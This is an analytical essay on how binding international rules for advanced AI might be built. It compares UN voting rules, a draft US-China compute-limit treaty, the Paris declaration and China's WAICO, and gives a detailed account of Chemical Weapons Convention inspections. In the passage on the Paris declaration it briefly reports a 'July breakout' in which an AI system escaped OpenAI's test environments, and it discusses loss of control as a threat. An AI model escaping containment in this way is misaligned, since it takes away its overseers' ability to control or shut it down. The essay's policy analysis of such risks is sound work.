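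Even a well-meaning authority might keep restrictions for too long. In 1961 governments put cannabis in the strictest category of the UN's main drug treaty, alongside heroin. The World Health Organization recommended removing it from that category in 2019 because cannabis had some medical value. The UN's drugs commission agreed only in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25. A similar delay in lifting restrictions on AI might hold up a new medicine for years, and nobody would know which patients the medicine would have saved.

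A narrow mandate deals with some of these dangers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that states begin with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. An inspector authorized only to check whether a model helps people make pathogens would have no authority to examine what it says about the Communist Party. The OPCW has inspected chemical plants since 1997 without taking over the chemical industry. A mandate to prevent loss of control would be harder to keep narrow, since almost any capable system could arguably fall under it.

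Voting rules can help as well. At the International Monetary Fund, countries have votes roughly in line with their economic weight, and the biggest decisions need 85 percent of the vote. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, so it can block those decisions alone. An AI authority could give the United States and China similar weight, which would protect each from the other and probably make both more willing to join. But this would also remove much of the reason for involving the UN, because small countries such as Barbados would once again have almost no say.

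The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a fairer method. If its members can't reach consensus on tightening the limits on a chemical, they need a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. An AI authority could require separate majorities of the states with frontier laboratories and the states without them. Neither group could then impose a new restriction on the other. But the same rule would make it harder to lift a restriction that was no longer needed, so restrictions should probably expire after a few years unless both groups renewed them.

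These safeguards would make censorship and stagnation much less likely. They would do little to reduce the risk from the joint laboratory, because voting rules only work while the people running the laboratory obey the votes. The simplest protection would be an authority that could refuse permission for dangerous systems but could not build them. States would then have to give up on a joint laboratory, or at least put it under a separate organisation and hold it to the same limits as everyone else.

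Opponents also have to compare a global authority with the current situation, in which power over AI is already concentrated. Yoshua Bengio named concentration of power as one of three major threats at the same Council meeting, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Governments can also put heavy pressure on the few leading companies. Trump has boasted of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and Roytburg reports that the administration had already stalled the release of one of Anthropic's models. Kratsios's warning about tyranny applies at least as much to a national government with that much power as to an international body.

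Caplan's argument still has some force after this comparison. The United States and China can each limit what the other does with AI, and people who dislike one country's rules can sometimes move to another. A single authority that owned the best systems would remove both protections, but one that owned none and could only enforce a short list of prohibitions would leave them largely in place.

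## The case for starting with fewer states

A government can want binding rules for AGI and still think the UN is the wrong place to begin. An agreement among 193 states usually takes years, and most of those states have no frontier laboratory to restrain. A smaller group could settle the rules sooner and let others join later. Choosing the group is the hard part. The United States and China have the leading laboratories, but they are rivals and neither has offered to stop. China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. France, Canada and Japan are more willing, and have much less to give up.

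### The United States and China first

The most detailed plan for a pact between the two leaders is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, but the treaty would halt development, possibly for decades, before AGI could automate AI research, because such systems might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

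MIRI's researchers start with the United States and China because a pause by either one alone would achieve little. If the United States stopped, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries therefore have to agree first and then bring everyone else in.

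The main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

This limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. There could be exceptions for things like medical software and self-driving cars.

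A limit on computing would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The treaty therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, including publishing or teaching it. This ban may be the hardest part of the treaty for a democracy to accept. Owners of more than about $500,000 worth of top AI chips, at 2025 prices, would also have to keep them in monitored buildings.

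An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members, and both would have to agree before it could act. A technical body under the Council would monitor compliance and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This is much faster than a normal treaty amendment, which is sensible for a technology that changes every few months.

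The Council shares a weakness with the UN. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs both members' consent, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. MIRI's proposal partly makes up for this by letting each country also rely on its own intelligence services.

All other countries would have fewer rights than they have at the UN. The Council could amend the treaty without their consent. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A country that never joined could not buy the chips, and as a last resort members could sabotage or bomb its data centres. India, for example, would in practice have to obey a treaty it had not written or signed.

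MIRI answers that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. If that is right, India's consent matters less than whether the halt works, just as nobody would wait for a country's consent before stopping it from releasing a deadly virus. But if MIRI is wrong, two powers would be denying the rest of the world a very useful technology for decades. How much legitimacy a club needs depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

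Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join willingly once they understand the danger, in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses, and they would keep economic sanctions for the reluctant. They also sketch a gradual route, which they call hypothetical:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on things like power grids and hospitals.
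2. Their officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before very large training runs. Other countries can begin making similar disclosures in the same format.
3. The two countries negotiate the limits and test ways to check them, while more countries make safety commitments.
4. The group turns all this into the formal treaty.

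The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, since warning the other government before a large training run takes little effort and might prevent a panic. The two governments set a small precedent in 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a two-country treaty would be quick to negotiate only after both countries wanted it, and MIRI's researchers admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September 2026 suggests that his government, at least, still isn't.

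### How the great powers wrote the UN Charter

The UN itself began as the project of a few states. According to a note by van der Merwe and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, American officials started planning it in 1939. By the end of 1943 their draft had a small council in which the four main Allied powers (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) had a veto, an assembly of all nations, a secretariat and a court. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe the note as rough, but this outline is well documented. The four powers agreed on the basics at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944. Fifty countries met in San Francisco in April 1945 and signed the Charter two months later.

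The smaller countries did widen what the General Assembly may discuss, among other changes. Many of them disliked the veto, and Australia led an attempt to narrow it. They accepted the veto because the great powers would not join the UN without it. Gladwyn Jebb, a British diplomat who worked on the plans, thought the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had been nearly perfect on paper. In his view, it failed because the great powers did not agree on the essentials, and no institutional design could make up for that.

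A few powerful states can write rules that nearly everyone else accepts, as they did in 1944. But those states were allies in a war they were winning, and the United States, which now leads the opposition to global AI governance, was the main sponsor. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, is a less encouraging precedent. The United States would not give up its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union would not accept the controls while only the Americans had bombs. AI looks more like this case, because one country is ahead of its rival and both know it.

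Rivals can write a treaty together when it restricts somebody else. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more countries to get the bomb. The United States and China might agree to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, or from third countries, long before they agree to limit themselves. Such an agreement would be worth having, though it would do nothing about an American or Chinese laboratory that lost control of its own system.

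Van der Merwe and Hadshar also stress politics at home. President Woodrow Wilson designed much of the League and then could not get the Senate to approve American membership. Franklin Roosevelt avoided this by bringing senior Republicans into the planning for the United Nations early. A formal AI treaty with China would likewise need two-thirds of the Senate, so a president who negotiated one without involving the opposition would probably fail to get it ratified.

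The Charter also lets the five permanent members keep their veto for as long as they like, because no amendment can take effect unless all five ratify it. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China decide whether any other country ever joined the Executive Council. Countries that accepted this as an emergency measure should expect the two to keep that power after the emergency ends.

### Middle powers first

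Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue that an international agency for AI could start without the United States and China. Simon Chesterman is a law professor at the National University of Singapore, Wendy Hall is a British computer scientist, and both served on the UN's Advisory Body on AI. They accept that the United States and China are indispensable in the long run, but don't think the two should be able to hold the process "hostage at the outset". They suggest that countries such as Britain, France, Germany, Singapore, India, Japan and South Korea could found an International AI Agency with scientists, civil society and responsible companies, and build its legitimacy over time.

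The agency would keep a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, train regulators, and give governments a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. Hardly any of this requires the United States or China to sign an agreement. British and Singaporean scientists can agree, without China's approval, on how to test whether a model helps people make pathogens. But they need access to the model to test it, and unless a law requires the company to give them access, the company decides.

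Chesterman and Hall reply that the main conflict over AI is between private companies and the public, and that the one between East and West is secondary. They are partly right, since every government has trouble supervising these companies. But a company that dislikes a foreign regulator can ask its own government for help, and the US government has a great deal of influence over what OpenAI shares with a foreign agency.

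Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has proposed a "technology stability" body. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from countries including the United States and China. No treaty gives the board power over its members, who agree on standards by consensus, put them into their own rules and review one another's progress.

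An AI body on this pattern could start quickly, and it might suit a White House that dislikes global authorities but still sends officials to the financial board. International banking standards could take effect through national regulators, which already had the power to inspect banks and shut them down. But few countries have an AI regulator with comparable power over a frontier laboratory, so many members would have nobody to enforce the AI body's standards.

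The middle powers have made the most progress with the declaration that Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as signatories. By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The number of national leaders backing it had doubled by the Bridgetown summit two weeks later.

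The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models for misuse and loss of control, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They want to warn one another about serious incidents, and governments promised whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, the issue in Mottley's complaint about the Barbadian bank.

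The companies' best promise is to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. The July breakout started inside OpenAI's own test environments, so this promise addresses a real danger that rules about selling models would miss. But the mechanisms work only on models the company controls, so a developer can't shut down copies that people have downloaded.

Other promises are weaker. Companies will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that already admits evaluators may not have to change anything. Canada's text calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French president's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification", as the Dutch one does, but the signatories gave nobody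 the job of verifying. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that there are no shared limits on risk that would oblige a company to stop, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

It is still impressive that Macron got American companies to sign something their own government did not, even though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. A club that includes companies can bypass a reluctant government, but companies can leave it more easily than a state can leave a treaty, especially if a competitor outside the club gets ahead.

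Middle powers have one means of pressure that they rarely mention. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials. The Netherlands and Japan both signed in Paris, and in theory they could refuse to supply chipmakers whose customers rejected safety testing. But ASML depends on American parts, and Washington has already used its influence to restrict what the company sells to China. Restricting supplies to put pressure on the United States would take more nerve than any of these governments has shown, but because they have that option, the middle powers' weakness is partly a choice.

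### China's rival organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

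WAICO is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Before the launch, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a platform for cooperation on innovation and a response to poorer countries' calls to close the digital divide. A member could pursue all of these aims without limiting any training runs. So far WAICO is mainly a body for sharing benefits, but it might still take up safety, because SESEC found that it had not yet settled its leadership and governance.

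This seems to be a large part of its appeal. Chesterman and Hall name no African or Latin American country among the states that might start their agency. China went to those regions first and offered them founding membership. For a government with no laboratory and few computers, practical help with AI may well be more useful this year than a public collection of test results. A Western-led club that wants these countries to adopt its standards will need to offer something comparable.

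Unlike the Paris group, WAICO also includes one of the two leading AI powers. If China ever got WAICO to adopt a safety rule, it could make Chinese laboratories obey it. The danger is that WAICO and the Paris signatories develop separate tests, and companies seek approval under the easier one. Smaller members would also find it awkward to criticise a Chinese model in an organisation that China founded and hosts. China would then have international backing for its own standards, much as the United States hopes to have for its technology.

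### From a club to a worldwide treaty

In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the UN's disarmament conference, where consensus rules had delayed progress. The treaty was ready to sign fourteen months later, and around 160 countries are now parties. The UN Secretary-General became its official keeper. A middle-power agreement on AI could use the same arrangement, which would link it to the UN without giving the Security Council control over it.

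But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia and no longer felt safe without mines. An AI club might break up in the same way if a country outside it seemed about to build AGI, so even a club with good standards would still need the leading powers to join.

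The IAEA had a more promising start. Eight countries, all Western or close to the West, began drafting its statute in the mid-1950s. In 1956 they brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, and later that year a conference of about 80 states at UN headquarters adopted the statute. The original eight gained speed by starting alone, and they opened the text to their rivals while it could still change. The Paris signatories could do the same by inviting China and some of WAICO's other members to help write the testing standards before those standards are fixed as a Western product.

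The G20 is a possible meeting place because its members include the United States, China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and several of the Paris signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. After the Paris meeting, the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026). The G20 works by consensus and cannot bind anyone, so it could at best agree on a text for a treaty conference to consider.

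Whoever drafts that treaty will want a privileged place in it. The IAEA's statute handles this better than the UN Charter does, because it reserves board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology without naming them, so the list can change. An AI treaty could reserve seats for the states with the most advanced laboratories at the time. The United States and China would get seats at the start, and India or France could earn them later without needing permission from either.

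## How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

Drafters of an AI treaty will probably borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it already does several things such a treaty would have to do. It binds 193 states, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. Under the convention, foreign inspectors visit private factories that make ordinary products such as ink and pesticides.

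### What a state accepts when it joins

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention promises never to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy any it has, and destroy or convert the factories that made them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of these weapons in war, and many governments kept stockpiles so that they could retaliate in kind. The convention forbids such retaliation and allows no reservations to its articles.

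A treaty binds states rather than companies, so each party has to write the ban into its own criminal law. It also sets up a National Authority, an office that collects information from companies and deals with the OPCW. Britain passed its law in 1996, before the convention took effect. The Government of India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) also covers Indian citizens abroad, but most of it came into force only in July 2005, eight years after the convention did. India was already destroying its chemical weapons by then, so a gap in national law doesn't necessarily mean bad faith.

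A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, where it keeps them, and any factory that has made them since 1946. After that, it may move the weapons out of storage only to destroy them. Under the convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the OPCW sends each government the names, nationalities and qualifications of its inspectors, and the government has 30 days to reply. It can reject individual inspectors, perhaps because it suspects them of spying, but must still accept inspection.

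Inspectors then check the weapons against the declaration and are present while the destruction plant runs. The state chooses how to destroy the weapons, but it may not dump them at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits. It pays for the destruction and, in principle, for the inspections.

### A weapon defined by its purpose

Many toxic chemicals have legitimate uses, so the convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Shells and other devices designed to spread poison also count as chemical weapons, even when empty.

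Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to purify drinking water, but an army that puts the same chlorine into a bomb has made a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists.

Inspectors can check whether the quantity of a chemical fits its stated purpose, even though they can't observe intentions. A laboratory testing antidotes to the nerve agent sarin might need a few grams of it, but half a tonne would make that explanation hard to believe.

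The criterion also covers chemicals that did not exist or were still secret when diplomats wrote the treaty. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in a secret Soviet programme. The treaty's lists did not include Novichoks, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Members added these agents to the strictest list in November 2019, their first change to the lists, and it took effect the following June. The OPCW (2020) told governments to declare the new entries under the existing rules for that list.

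The lists therefore guide monitoring and do not limit the ban. Until 2020, a laboratory that made a small amount of Novichok for a weapon was breaking the treaty, but one that made it for defensive research had no specific duty to report it. The ban's general definition can cover new chemicals without being amended, but monitoring them still depends on updating the lists.

### The three schedules

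The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how useful they are as weapons and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers weapons with almost no other use, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. The Convention also covers factories that make other organic chemicals, because some of these factories could switch to making poisons.

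| Group | Example | Declaration above | Inspection above | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 g a year for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
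| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides and solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Schedule 2 has three thresholds because the chemicals on it vary so much. The lowest applies to BZ, a drug that armies once developed to incapacitate soldiers, and the highest to ingredients such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 1 also has a national ceiling of one tonne in total, whatever the purpose.

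These thresholds save a great deal of work by exempting small users, such as a school laboratory with a bottle of solvent. But they are a compromise with industry, since a terrorist group could do terrible harm with far less than 30 tonnes of phosgene. The system is designed to catch governments preparing for war, and it leaves smaller thefts and purchases mainly to the police.

### One plant's year

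Suppose a British company uses 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. That exceeds both the 1 tonne that triggers a declaration and the 10 tonnes that make the site liable to inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires Britain to tell the OPCW by early November what the plant expects to do the following year. If the company later plans extra work with the chemical, the government must declare it at least five days before the work starts. By the end of March, Britain must also report what the plant did the previous year.

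The company fills in the forms for this. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), it has to list how much thiodiglycol it bought, used, sold and threw away, which countries any imports or exports involved, and how much of a listed chemical the plant could produce at full capacity. It is a crime to miss the deadline without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information. A company can't avoid declaring a chemical by splitting production among plants on one site. If three plants make 50, 30 and 45 kilograms of a chemical with a 100-kilogram threshold, the company has to declare it because the total is 125 kilograms.

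The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for factories, says that British Schedule 2 sites are inspected every three to four years on average. The OPCW picks sites with an algorithm that weighs the risk they pose and the time since their last inspection, and companies can't know when they will be inspected next.

The company gets at least two days' warning of an inspection. Two to four inspectors fly in, or as many as six if they plan to take samples. British officials meet them at the airport, check their passports and sealed equipment, and escort them to the plant. Managers then have up to three hours to explain the site, though an hour is usually enough.

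The inspectors walk through the plant, the control room, the laboratories, the warehouses and the waste treatment works. They may also ask to see the first-aid room and the fire station, since a factory secretly making nerve agent would need unusual safety equipment. They look for any sign of a Schedule 1 chemical or that the thiodiglycol has been diverted from ink production.

Most of the proof comes from the company's records. If the company began the year with 5 tonnes and bought 42, it has to account for 47. Its records might show that 40 went into ink, 1 became waste and 6 are still in the tank. If only 30 tonnes went into ink, the inspectors would want to know where the other 10 had gone. They check the invoices, stock records and delivery notes for the previous three years, so a manager who wanted to hide a diversion would have to forge many documents that all agreed with each other.

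The company can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering a machine or logging off a computer. The British guide advises companies to do this sparingly, because routine secrecy makes inspectors suspicious. Before leaving, the team writes a preliminary report, which the company can read and correct.

Small errors, such as an outdated company name, are common and only need to be corrected in the next declaration. A significant omission becomes an "issue requiring further attention", which stays open until the government fixes it. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which means that missing records or locked doors prevented the inspectors from confirming that nothing is missing. Uncertainties are very rare, and a British company that caused one could face prosecution.

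These measures are good at preventing a government from using an ordinary factory as cover for making chemical weapons. They are much less effective against a secret factory, which a cheating government would leave off its declaration.

Large countries also receive fairly few inspections for the number of sites they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* limits the combined number of inspections a country can receive each year at Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants. The limit is three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 can receive only 20, so an average site there would be inspected once every 50 years.

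India's National Authority (2024) counted 383 inspections in India up to June 2024. There were 25 in 2019 and only 7 in 2020, when the pandemic kept most inspectors at home.

### Challenge inspections

The convention addresses secret factories through challenge inspections. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, declared or not. It doesn't have to try milder steps first, although the convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article encourages it to ask the other government for an explanation, which that government must provide within ten days.

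A request for an inspection goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An accused government therefore needs 31 other members to block an inspection, whereas a single permanent member can block action in the Security Council.

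The government under suspicion gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It doesn't have to let them into the site at once, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets these outer limits for a site that nobody has declared:

| Hours after the team lands | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
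| 24 | The host accepts the boundary that the accuser drew, or proposes a wider one |
| 36 | The team reaches the boundary and starts watching the exits |
| 108 | The team gets access inside |

The inspection can then last 84 hours. Including the 12 hours' notice, a government could have five days between learning of the request and letting inspectors in. Five days is probably too short to dismantle a factory and remove every trace of nerve agent, since residues cling to pipes and soil, but it may well be long enough to empty a small laboratory. Inspectors watch the exits to prevent this, but they can't search people who leave or their private cars.

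Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see, which is called managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, or limit the inspectors to a few buildings they choose at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it hid does not breach the convention, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from a doorway. The host may use these measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach.

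Under managed access, the host may also restrict the testing of samples to scheduled chemicals and the products they break down into. This can prevent inspectors from finding unlisted poisons that the general purpose criterion forbids. Such a test would have missed Novichoks, for example, before they were added to the schedules in 2020.

According to the British guide, no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba accused the United States of breaking it at Guantánamo Bay, but neither asked for inspectors. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of bombing suspected sites in Syria.

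No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the reasons are partly guesswork because governments rarely explain requests they didn't make. An accuser has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or an intercepted message. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim to be innocent, even if it moved the evidence in time. The accused might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own secret sites. Private talks carry none of these risks. The lack of precedent also makes each government more reluctant to go first, because the first request would look like an extraordinary accusation.

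The power may still deter some cheating, since no government can be certain that its rivals will never use it, but that deterrent must weaken the longer the power goes unused. A new treaty could copy the voting rule but have inspectors make a few short-notice visits each year to sites chosen at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

### Who decides and who pays

All the member states meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties, with one vote each. They try to reach consensus on important matters, and if they can't, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting. The Executive Council, which handles business between these meetings, needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. Council members serve for two years, and each region has a fixed number of seats, some of them reserved for the countries with the largest chemical industries.

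No country has a veto or a permanent seat on the Convention's Executive Council. Russia lost an election for a Council seat in November 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄常駐代表：禁止化學武器組織執行理事會中超三分之一的席位由擁有共同軍事利益的國家佔據* (2026). Russia's representative complained that countries with shared military interests would now hold more than a third of the seats, enough to block an important decision if they vote together.

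A Technical Secretariat of roughly 500 people, including the inspectors, does the daily work. It costs about €83 million a year, which is very little for an organisation that monitors the chemical industry in 193 countries. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed a return to 241 industry inspections in 2027, after years with fewer.

Even that number now looks doubtful. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that a quarter of the 2026 budget was missing in late November, mainly because the United States, the largest contributor, had not paid its full share. The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told her staff that operational activities would pause in December. The United States had also stopped its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical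 Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

So the United States can't veto an inspection in the Council, but it can withhold the money inspectors need to travel. An AI inspectorate could reduce this danger by charging the companies it inspects, as many national regulators do, and frontier developers could easily afford the fees. The inspectorate would then have to avoid becoming too friendly with the companies that fund it, but regulators are familiar with that problem, and it is more manageable than having to close whenever a large member withholds funding.

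### Seventy-two thousand tonnes

On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon in the American stockpile, a rocket filled with sarin. The OPCW (2023) announced that this completed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons its members had declared. Eight states had declared stockpiles, and Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of the total.

Russia and the United States were years late in destroying their chemical weapons. The convention gave its original members until April 2007 and allowed one extension, to April 2012. Russia, which had struggled to pay for the work, finished in 2017. The United States finished in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, though Israel National News reported that it met a later commitment to finish by September of that year. Americans who lived near the depots had objected to incinerators, and the army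 had to develop other methods for some sites.

In 2011 the other members decided to let countries that were late in destroying their stockpiles carry on, with extra reporting and visits. This was a sensible use of verification, because inspectors at the plants let everyone see that the stockpiles were shrinking and that the delays were mostly due to money and engineering. Without inspectors, a missed deadline would have looked a lot like an attempt to keep the weapons.

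The 72,304 tonnes cover only what governments declared. The OPCW has never been able to confirm that Syria declared everything, and states still have to clear up old weapons that armies buried or abandoned. Even so, no other treaty has eliminated so large a share of a class of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

### Why it worked

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that strong inspection powers have been vital to the OPCW and that an AI agreement will probably need them too. Both conclusions may be right, but inspections can only confirm that a government has given up its weapons. The leading governments wanted to give theirs up for other reasons.

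By the 1980s chemical weapons were of little use to the superpowers. Soldiers with masks and protective suits could survive most attacks, the wind could blow the poison back, and nuclear weapons were a far more frightening deterrent. An editorial from VOA, the American government's broadcaster, called the US stockpile "obsolete" when the last of it was gone. But Iraq used chemical weapons effectively in the 1980s against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, many of whom had no protection. Low military value explains why the United States and Russia gave up so much, but not why weaker countries joined. An AI treaty would lack this advantage, because nobody thinks of advanced AI as obsolete.

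There was also a taboo, mostly against using chemical weapons rather than making them. People had regarded gas with particular horror since the First World War, and the main armies of the Second World War hardly used it on the battlefield, although they had plenty. But the superpowers still made tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, and Iraq received little punishment for using them. The taboo probably made the treaty easier to defend in public but wasn't strong enough to produce it. AI has no comparable taboo, and diplomats can't write one into a treaty, although a disaster might create one.

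Agreement between Washington and Moscow mattered more. The United States proposed challenge inspections in 1984, and for three years the Soviet Union refused to make them compulsory. It accepted compulsory inspections in 1987, as Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to end the arms race. The two governments began exchanging figures on their stockpiles in 1989 and agreed in 1990 to stop production. The 1990 agreement never took effect, but it showed other countries that both were serious. In 1991 the United States also dropped its demand to keep the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, and diplomats finished the treaty the following year.

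This sequence is good evidence that the treaty needed political willingness before better design could help. Inspections of undeclared sites were proposed before the Soviet Union was willing to accept them, and a better draft in 1984 would almost certainly have failed. Once the Soviet Union agreed, the United States began to worry about its own secret sites and settled for weaker inspections than it had proposed. Governments may be most willing to support intrusive inspections when they expect the other side to refuse them.

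The chemical industry's support was partly luck and partly good preparation. Companies earned very little from chemical weapons and disliked being associated with them, so their main concerns about a ban were paperwork and the risk of losing trade secrets. Negotiators addressed these concerns by consulting the companies early and running trial inspections in real factories, and managed access came partly from that experience. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the industry's main American association lobbied in favour and warned that staying out could cost about $600 million a year in exports.

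An AI treaty could and should copy the consultation and the trial inspections, because engineers will spot impractical rules sooner than diplomats will. But chemical companies were indifferent to the banned product, whereas a limit on frontier models would restrict what AI companies are trying to sell. AI companies would support such a limit only if they feared an accident, feared being liable for one, or wanted their competitors to face the same limits.

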